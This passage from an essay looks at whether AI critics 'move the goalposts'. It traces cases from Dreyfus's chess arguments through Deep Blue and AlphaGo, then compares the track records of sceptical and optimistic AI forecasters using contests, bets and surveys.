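Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of general ability. Other critics have not, so if an AI does eight of the tasks, they can still reply that the tasks were a poor test. People who are impressed by the AI will then accuse them of moving the goalposts. The longest-running dispute of this kind is about chess.

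### Two arguments about the same change

The historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in AI: once a program solves a problem, people stop thinking that the problem takes intelligence. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The usual name for the pattern is the AI effect. As a case against the critics, it goes like this:

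1. Before machines could do T, people treated T as a sign of intelligence.
2. A machine did T.
3. People then stopped treating T as a sign of intelligence.
4. Nothing relevant had changed except that a machine could now do it.
5. So people changed the standard to avoid giving a machine credit.

In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggests as a motive that people "don't like the idea that their brains are protein machines". He may be right, but a view can be true even if people hold it for a bad reason.

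Step 4 is the weak point. When a machine does T, people usually learn how it does it and what it still can't do, and either could be a good reason to reconsider. The argument also treats "people" as a single person who changed their mind, but a philosopher who dismisses a chess program may never have thought that chess showed intelligence.

Critics who drop a test can defend themselves with what we might call the correction argument:

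1. People used T as a test for A because they believed that only a machine with A could do T.
2. A machine did T.
3. That machine lacks A.
4. So a machine can do T without A, and the belief was false.
5. So T is not a good test for A.

This argument is valid, but step 3 needs evidence of its own. A critic who says that the machine lacks A simply because it is a machine, or because we know how it works, has assumed the answer.

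Even when the correction is sound, step 4 contradicts the necessity claim. A forecaster who said that T would have to wait for A, and who now argues that T never needed A, has admitted that the forecast was wrong. The absence claim may still be true, but the forecaster misjudged which tasks need A and so deserves less trust about the next one.

### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, had gone further in 1958, writing that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

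*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation (Dreyfus, 1965), compared such promises with the results. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and five years later "no chess program" could "play even amateur chess". To explain the failure, Dreyfus used a transcript that Simon had published, in which a player notices that an opposing rook is undefended and only then starts to work through possible moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". He argued that players zero in through a vague awareness of the whole board, while computers could only count out, which is hopeless in chess because the number of possibilities grows so fast.

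Figures from the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, a fierce critic of Dreyfus, show how fast the number of move sequences grows as a player looks further ahead. A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and a draughts player about 7, so looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences in chess and about 118,000 in draughts.

Dreyfus listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games". He concluded that significant progress on such activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only known example.

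In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and lost. He later described himself as a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game, adding only his statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

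Dreyfus was right about that sentence, and people went on misquoting him for decades. *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces how the press turned his report of one lost game in 1960 into a claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Dreyfus said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer in 1997 that he had held from the beginning that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find support for this in his 1965 report, which allows that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules. But the report also puts chess among the games that computers could not handle in practice.

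But the remark about computers of an entirely different sort was a prediction, and it failed. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer, and so did every champion program after it.

Papert, who had arranged the game, argued in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus could no longer say where the limit on machines was, whichever of two replies he gave. Dreyfus could say that Mac Hack was insignificant because it was no world champion. But then he was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and he had no reason to call AI researchers deluded for hoping to match ordinary people. Or he could admit a mistake about chess and keep the general theory. But he had used the same method to judge translation and problem solving, so people would need a reason to trust it there.

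Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. By 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was examining about 200 million sequences a second, enough to cover those 729 million in under four seconds.

Dreyfus had overlooked recorded games as well as raw speed. Martin and Williams reconstruct his case as a process of elimination. A computer could play chess by tracing every possible game, by using a mathematical shortcut like the one that solves the matchstick game nim, or by following rules of thumb about which moves to consider. Tracing every game was impossible, nobody knew a shortcut, and Dreyfus argued that experts could never put their skill into rules. Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games. If a position had come up before, the program gave extra weight to moves that strong players had made there and gone on to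 win with. It could therefore draw on experts' skill without anyone having to state that skill as rules. Bar-Hillel had overlooked text as a source of knowledge in much the same way. Most of Deep Blue's strength still came from search, since the old games helped only when a position had occurred before.

### Hofstadter, Deep Blue and the flapping wings

Hofstadter claimed much more clearly that beating anyone at chess would require general intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought a program might one day beat anyone, but it would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game by saying "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

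In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis judged that events had "thoroughly disproved" Hofstadter's prediction. He pointed out that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. These gaps are the independent evidence that step 3 of the correction argument needs. They show that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence, so playing superb chess didn't require it.

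Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the match by stepping back from the game to see where the program was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch fifteen months later. Davis had allowed for this by writing that, even if a computer won, a reasoner who can abstract would be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That claim may well be true, but it is no longer a prediction about chess.

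Hofstadter had already changed his mind. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter after the 1996 match, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now realised that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings. Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying a plane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

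They agreed about what Deep Blue did but not about what "thinking" means. Deep Blue thought about chess if the word means achieving a result, as "flying" does, but not if it means the process people go through, as "flapping" names a process. Hofstadter had always been interested in the process. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds to Deep Blue's chess with "so what?", because it doesn't explain how Kasparov sees a board. But his 1979 forecast was about results, so his interest in the process doesn't make it correct.

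McDermott, a Yale computer scientist who had told his students that a win was many years away, also thought Deep Blue's narrowness was a good reason to deny that it was intelligent. It couldn't pick up a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that it wasn't intelligent because it only searched "blindly". Any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and each neuron in Kasparov's brain was as blind as Deep Blue's circuits. Suppose a grandmaster recognises a position by unconsciously comparing it with 10,000 others. We call this insight because nobody sees the work, but we would call the same comparison mechanical in a computer, where we can see it.

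### A hundred years for Go

In the 1996 story, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested either playing Go or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, many people chose Go. According to Smithsonian Magazine, critics said that chess had been relatively simple and that Go, which seemed to depend on intuition and a sense of beauty, was the true test. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later, in March 2016.

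Dreyfus had put Go in the same class as chess in 1965, so it was not an excuse that people made up after losing at chess. Programmers in 1997 already knew that brute-force search would not work for Go, and they thought that a program would have to recognise subtle patterns, as people do. AlphaGo did this with neural networks, which picked out a few promising moves before a search explored them. This closely resembles Dreyfus's zeroing in followed by counting out. The claim that good Go requires something like intuition may therefore have survived, and Hut was wrong about how long it would take machines to play well. But AlphaGo could only play Go, which contradicts the idea that a machine with this kind of intuition would be close to human intelligence in general.

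Some writers rejected the test before any machine passed it. Wired's *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can’t Win* (2014) called it a deep mistake to treat Go as a battle of intellects between people and machines. The article appeared two years before AlphaGo's victory, so it can't be accused of changing the standard after the fact. But it also claims that computers can't "win" at anything until they can feel joy in victory. That standard is too strict for people, since a champion who feels nothing after winning has still won.

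### Telling a correction from an excuse

Four questions help to show whether someone who drops a test is correcting a mistake or protecting a belief:

- Did anyone raise the objection before a machine passed?
- Would people meet the new standard?
- Does the new position predict something that could turn out to be false?
- Has the forecaster become less confident?

The simplest check for the AI effect is to ask whether we would judge a person's performance the same way. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, described on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer a player who faces an opponent behind a curtain. If the curtain opens on a person, the player says the moves were intelligent, but if it opens on a box, the player says they were just number crunching. A fair standard would give the same verdict on the same evidence, though the evidence can include more than the moves. We knew that Deep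 Blue, unlike a person who plays like Kasparov, could not hold a conversation.

The question about predictions comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He argued in 1970 that scientists never give up a theory at the first failure, and are right not to. A research programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters defend, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Lakatos called such a change progressive if it predicts something new and the prediction is at least sometimes right. The astronomers' change was progressive because they could use it to predict where to look for Neptune, which observers found in 1846. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain away each failure after it happens. In the forecasts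 about AI, the hard core is usually the absence claim, and the claim that some particular task needs the missing ability is one of the assumptions around it. Critics may replace that assumption, but the new one should lead to a prediction we could check.

By this standard Dreyfus did better in 1997 than in 1965. On television, Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts and challenged him to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, would never do. Dreyfus answered that if Cog's program worked by manipulating symbols according to rules, it would never understand natural language. He added that a computer simulating the brain's neurons might well be intelligent. He had quietly narrowed his claim, since in 1965 he had ruled out digital computers altogether and now he ruled out only one way of programming them. The new claim was still risky, and it has held up well. Machines became fluent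 through neural networks, which are at least loosely modelled on the brain, while Lenat's decades of hand-written facts did not make Cyc fluent. Dreyfus never said how to test for understanding, so only this looser version of his prediction, about fluency, can be scored.

The question about confidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* lists the defences they used when they were wrong. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, that it had almost come true, or that it was only early. Others said that they had made the right mistake, since it was better to err in that direction. Any of these can be true in a particular case, but the experts showed their bias by using them mainly for failed forecasts and taking much less interest in whether a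 successful one had been lucky. Tetlock had also asked them beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if they, or their opponents, were right about the world. From their answers he calculated how far they should change their minds, and those who had been wrong usually changed them less than that.

The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that T requires A. The critic also thinks T has a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date if it requires A, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If T arrives by then, the chance that it requires A falls to

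0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

The critic should go from near certainty to roughly even odds, before anyone has checked whether the machine has A. If it doesn't, the chance falls to zero.

### Winograd schemas, ARC-AGI, LeCun and the image bet

Hofstadter raised the objection to the Winograd schemas years before a program passed them, and the designers openly admitted their mistake. Most people could also do the tasks the designers proposed as replacements. Their predictions held up less well, because the methods they had doubted soon led to much more capable systems. Davis and Marcus did not apply the lesson when they later made a similar claim about what is necessary for agents.

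Chollet has the best record of the four. He suggested interactive tests long before models could play ARC-AGI-3, he chooses puzzles that people find easy, and he made a testable forecast of o3's score on ARC-AGI-2. After o3 beat ARC-AGI-1, he changed his mind about what such models could do and expected AGI sooner.

Whether LeCun moved the goalposts depends on the claim. He was already talking about self-driving cars before language models learned that objects on a table move with it, and his claims about acting in the physical world could still turn out to be false. His reply about the table, that a correct answer doesn't show understanding, is closer to an excuse, because we would normally accept the same answer from a child as a sign of understanding.

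Marcus had worried about training on published prompts in the image bet since 2022, so he did not invent the objection in 2025. By human standards, his bear with three heads is a fair test, but his tandem bicycle is not. His prediction for the end of 2027 could be proved wrong, provided he settles what would count against it. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but gave no sign that the result had made him less sure about the limits of language models.

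### When optimists do it

AI enthusiasts make the opposite mistake. They still believe that only a machine with A could do T, so when a machine does T, they say it has A. A sceptic who drops the test at least notices that this belief might be wrong.

In an early example from the 1960s, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby wrote that a program had found a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, "settling forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new". Dreyfus pointed out that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert, who was defending AI, added that no program had found it. Marvin Minsky had worked through some proposed rules by hand in 1956, and people had exaggerated the story as they retold it. Even a real discovery of this size would have settled very little.

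The names of tests encourage the same mistake. In 1976 McDermott mocked researchers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell's complaint about the names of benchmarks builds on his point. After programs beat the human scores on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The human scores mostly came from paid online workers. If the headlines had been right, the same programs should have done well with other texts and other kinds of question, which somebody could have checked before announcing the result.

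Simon defended his own forecast after giving up much of the reason for it. In 1996 he admitted that he had been wrong about the date. He said he had expected programs to catch up with people through selectivity, the skill of knowing where to look, and had not foreseen how much brute force would do. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it mixed brute force with some selectivity, as people do in different proportions. But the hope in 1958 was that a chess machine would reveal the core of human thought, and a program that relies mainly on a speed no person has doesn't do that.

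Alexander did better with the image bet, withdrawing his early claim of victory when outside judges disagreed with him.

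## How these forecasts compare with others on record

Computers took four times as long as Simon forecast to produce a chess champion, and a fifth as long as Hut forecast to beat people at Go. Anyone can make either optimists or sceptics look bad by choosing the right examples. A fair comparison needs each group's hit rate, the share of its forecasts that came true.

### Why a hit rate is hard to compute

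People remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. Suppose sceptics made 100 forecasts, of which 70 came true and 30 failed. If later writers quote half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, their collections will contain 15 failures and three or four successes, so a success rate of 70% will look like one below 20%. The successes are easy to forget because they often mean that something did not happen. For example, a correct forecast in 2015 that no robot would be folding a family's laundry by 2025 would not have made the news in 2025.

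Most forecasts that name a missing ability give no date, so they can be proved wrong but hardly ever proved right. A machine that translates well without understanding would refute the claim that good translation requires understanding. If no such machine appears, the claim stays open. A tally of settled forecasts would therefore consist mostly of failures, however good the forecasters were.

Scorers disagree even about forecasts that have dates. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, puts it at 7% for the same predictions.

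Luu's article, which is mainly about the AI industry critic Ed Zitron, is one of the few attempts to check a sceptic's predictions against what happened. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta a dying company and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were basically the same as a year before, which Luu considers obviously false. But Luu chose Zitron because he was the most widely cited sceptic Luu had seen, so his record doesn't represent sceptics in general. Most of the claims Luu examines in detail are also about business, not about abilities that machines lack.

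### Marcus's 16 out of 17

Marcus publishes a list of predictions each year and then scores it, which few critics do. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

In his newsletter, Marcus lists 16 predictions and, in a seventeenth entry, stands by three others he had made just before OpenAI announced o3. Only one of the 16, that "reasoning flubs" would continue, is explicitly about an ability. Another, that humanoid robots would still have poor situational awareness and cognitive flexibility, is partly about abilities. The rest are about outcomes such as AGI and reliable agents, faults such as made-up facts, or profits, regulation, copyright lawsuits and electricity. Marcus doesn't claim in any of the 16 that some achievement must wait for a missing ability, so his score is almost no evidence for or against his necessity claims.

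Many of the predictions were also safe. A handful of mistakes is enough to show that reasoning flubs continue, and a prediction of little change over a year is usually right. His score for 2024 is easier to dispute. He counted all seven predictions as right, with a "possible asterisk" for o3. One was that the year would bring no massive advance, with GPT-5 as the measure. GPT-5 did not appear, but the first reasoning models did, so whether he was right depends on whether the prediction is judged by GPT-5 alone or by its broader wording. He did admit he was "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI though he had doubted they would.

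### Collections of old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, drew on a database of 257 predictions from the literature since 1950. They analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

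Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority". Five people, including Brooks and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong divided the forecasters properly, 54% of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

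The 95 dated predictions leave out most forecasts about missing abilities. Armstrong and Sotala put such claims, including the claim that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology, into a separate category for later papers, but they explained why these claims are hard to date. People can predict "grind", or steady work with known methods, reasonably well because they have seen similar projects before, but they are bad at predicting "insight". Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a problem like that. The proof by Claude and Alpöge came 14 years later. Someone who says that current methods can't produce common sense is saying that it will take an insight, which may be right but is no reason to expect the insight to take fifty years instead of five.

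### Optimists who gave dates

For his 2016 study, Muehlhauser read histories of AI and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

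An even bolder forecast appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", so the quotation may be wrong.

The early optimists were badly wrong. In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% within 50. Both groups were too early. The other 42% correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

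After their forecasts failed, the optimists became more careful, and some made forecasts that were impossible to refute. In 1977, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He thought it would take between five and 500 years.

More recent optimists have gone back to short deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI has replaced few if any radiologists. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The annual review *2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the 2025 predictions it collected overestimated AI. It also warns of a selection effect, since people who expect something dramatic soon are more likely to make notable predictions.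 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, estimates that such biases make public statements about human-level AI too optimistic by less than a decade.

Some of the failed promises were only slightly early. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The review marked this as false in September, and a year later Anthropic reported passing that level for its own code. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof nine months after the deadline. Both forecasts failed, but predicting that AI would never do these things would have been a much larger mistake.

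### Forecasts with numbers attached

Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems, because organisers write the questions in advance and keep every answer. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached about 50%.

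*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers did better in the second year of the contest, but superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records on other topics, still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close. The MATH result was slightly below what he had thought most likely, and the result on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, was somewhat above.

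The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
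| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Much the same progress in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

Across all 38 questions that had been settled, the typical participant did no better than a program that always predicted no change. This matters for Marcus's score of 16 out of 17, because a list that mostly predicts no change can score well without any special insight into AI.

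Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu put money on their forecast. In April 2022 another writer had given at least a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU
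- a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator
- a score above 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test
- a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used $1 billion of hardware or an extremely large amount of computation
- a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

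They also bet $500 against $1,500 that no more than one would happen by 2030. The bet was worth making if they had more than a 25% chance of winning, and Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, two to three years before the first deadline. Before conceding, Barnett had reviewed the list and found poor reasoning behind nearly every item. He had trusted MATH's reputation for difficulty, but when he read the problems, he judged about 80% of them routine. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, which was already old. The trend in computing power alone would have been enough to produce the billion-dollar training run. He still thought only the forecast about the dishes was basically right.

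By the time of AI Digest's survey for 2025, forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of the year:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
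| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because of an outdated starting figure, and expected over three times as much public concern as there was. They were not typical forecasters, since most had found the survey through AI Digest and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But a person can expect test scores to rise quickly while doubting that the tests measure what matters,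 and respondents with longer timelines predicted the benchmarks about as well as the others.

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions in pairs. Each pair had an easier task that AI was given about an 80% chance of doing that year and a harder one given a 20% chance. By August, AI seemed to be reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, and it was doubtful whether it could plan even a child's birthday party.

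### Was it vagueness or pessimism?

Forecasters underestimated AI even in the tournament and the 2022 bet, which had precise questions, so vagueness doesn't explain why sceptics were wrong. But it did mean that some never had to admit it. Barnett had written down what would count as losing, so he could concede and pay, whereas Marcus and Davis can keep arguing about what "major progress" in common sense means.

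The tournament's superforecasters and experts were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts either. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

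A better explanation is that forecasters judged a task's difficulty by how hard it seemed for people. Barnett had done this with MATH. Some respondents to the 2025 survey reasoned that Cybench's professional security problems must be hard, instead of extending the existing trend. The designers of the Winograd schemas made a similar mistake about pronouns. When forecasters name an ability that a task supposedly requires, they have a theory to support their impression of its difficulty, and they tend to be more confident. The superforecasters gave AI about one chance in 43 of winning an Olympiad gold medal, while Newport said that no amount of training would let a language model plan.

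We can't tell from these records whether naming a missing ability makes forecasts less accurate. Barnett and Besiroglu deliberately gave no argument with their bet, and they lost anyway. A comparison would need two groups to answer the same dated questions, with only one group also required to say what AI lacked.

The kind of outcome being forecast seems to matter more. Sceptics have done worst on tasks with answers a computer can check, and optimists on whole jobs and AGI. Brooks's cautious forecasts about robot hands have held up, like Barnett's about the dishes. Revenue is an exception, since even a group of enthusiasts forecast too little of it.

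Some forecasters have learned from their mistakes. After the events of 2022 and early 2023, Barnett moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. Besiroglu went further, and by 2025 was betting that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, at a cost of at most $100,000 each.

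### Cremer's list of missing abilities

For *Deep Limitations?* (2021), the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about what deep learning could not do. They named dozens of limitations, including the lack of many abilities that Marcus, Pearl and LeCun considered missing. They often agreed that current systems lacked something (the absence claim) but disagreed about whether deep learning could eventually supply it (the route claim). Cremer traced the disagreements to five topics: abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, whether planning would emerge by itself, and learning by intervening in the world.

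In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed using limitations like those on the list as warning signs of rapid progress, rather than as grounds for forecasting that AI would stall. They compared these signs to the canaries that miners carried to detect bad air. Experts would draw a diagram with an arrow from each ability to the others that depend on it. An ability with many outgoing arrows would be a canary, because gaining it could bring rapid progress in the others. Two of their examples were symbol-like representations and flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations.

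Naming an ability in a diagram like this is more useful than predicting a long wait for it, because people can check each arrow. Each arrow means that AI needs one ability before it can have another. If AI gains the second ability before the first, the arrow was wrong, and the experts can redraw the diagram.

A sample of the limitations gives mixed results by late 2026:

| Limitation | State in late 2026 |
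|---|---|
| Grammar | Overcome. Models write grammatical text in many languages. |
| Mathematical reasoning | Overcome for proofs. A model found the counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem. |
| Reading comprehension | Mostly overcome, though models still miss some details in long texts. |
| Causal reasoning | Disputed. Models answer many causal questions, but critics deny that they have causal models. |
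| Common sense | Partly overcome. The best models answer most simple questions correctly, but not every time. |
| Learning from little data | Partly overcome. Models learn small new games as efficiently as people, after training on vast amounts of text. |
| Forming theories and hypotheses | Unclear. People still choose most of the important questions. |
| Learning new things without forgetting old ones | Not overcome in ordinary use, since developers freeze a model's weights before release. |

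The sample is small and favours abilities with good evidence either way, so it can't establish a success rate for the full list. But deep learning has produced some of the abilities that experts doubted it could, usually with added reinforcement learning, and not in the order a person would learn them. Models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but still could not remember a user's corrections from one month to the next without notes.

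Flexible memory may be a poor early warning sign. If it includes learning on the job, AI has already made a great deal of progress without it. And if Patel is right that AI will automate AI research before it can learn on the job, people watching for flexible memory would be warned too late.
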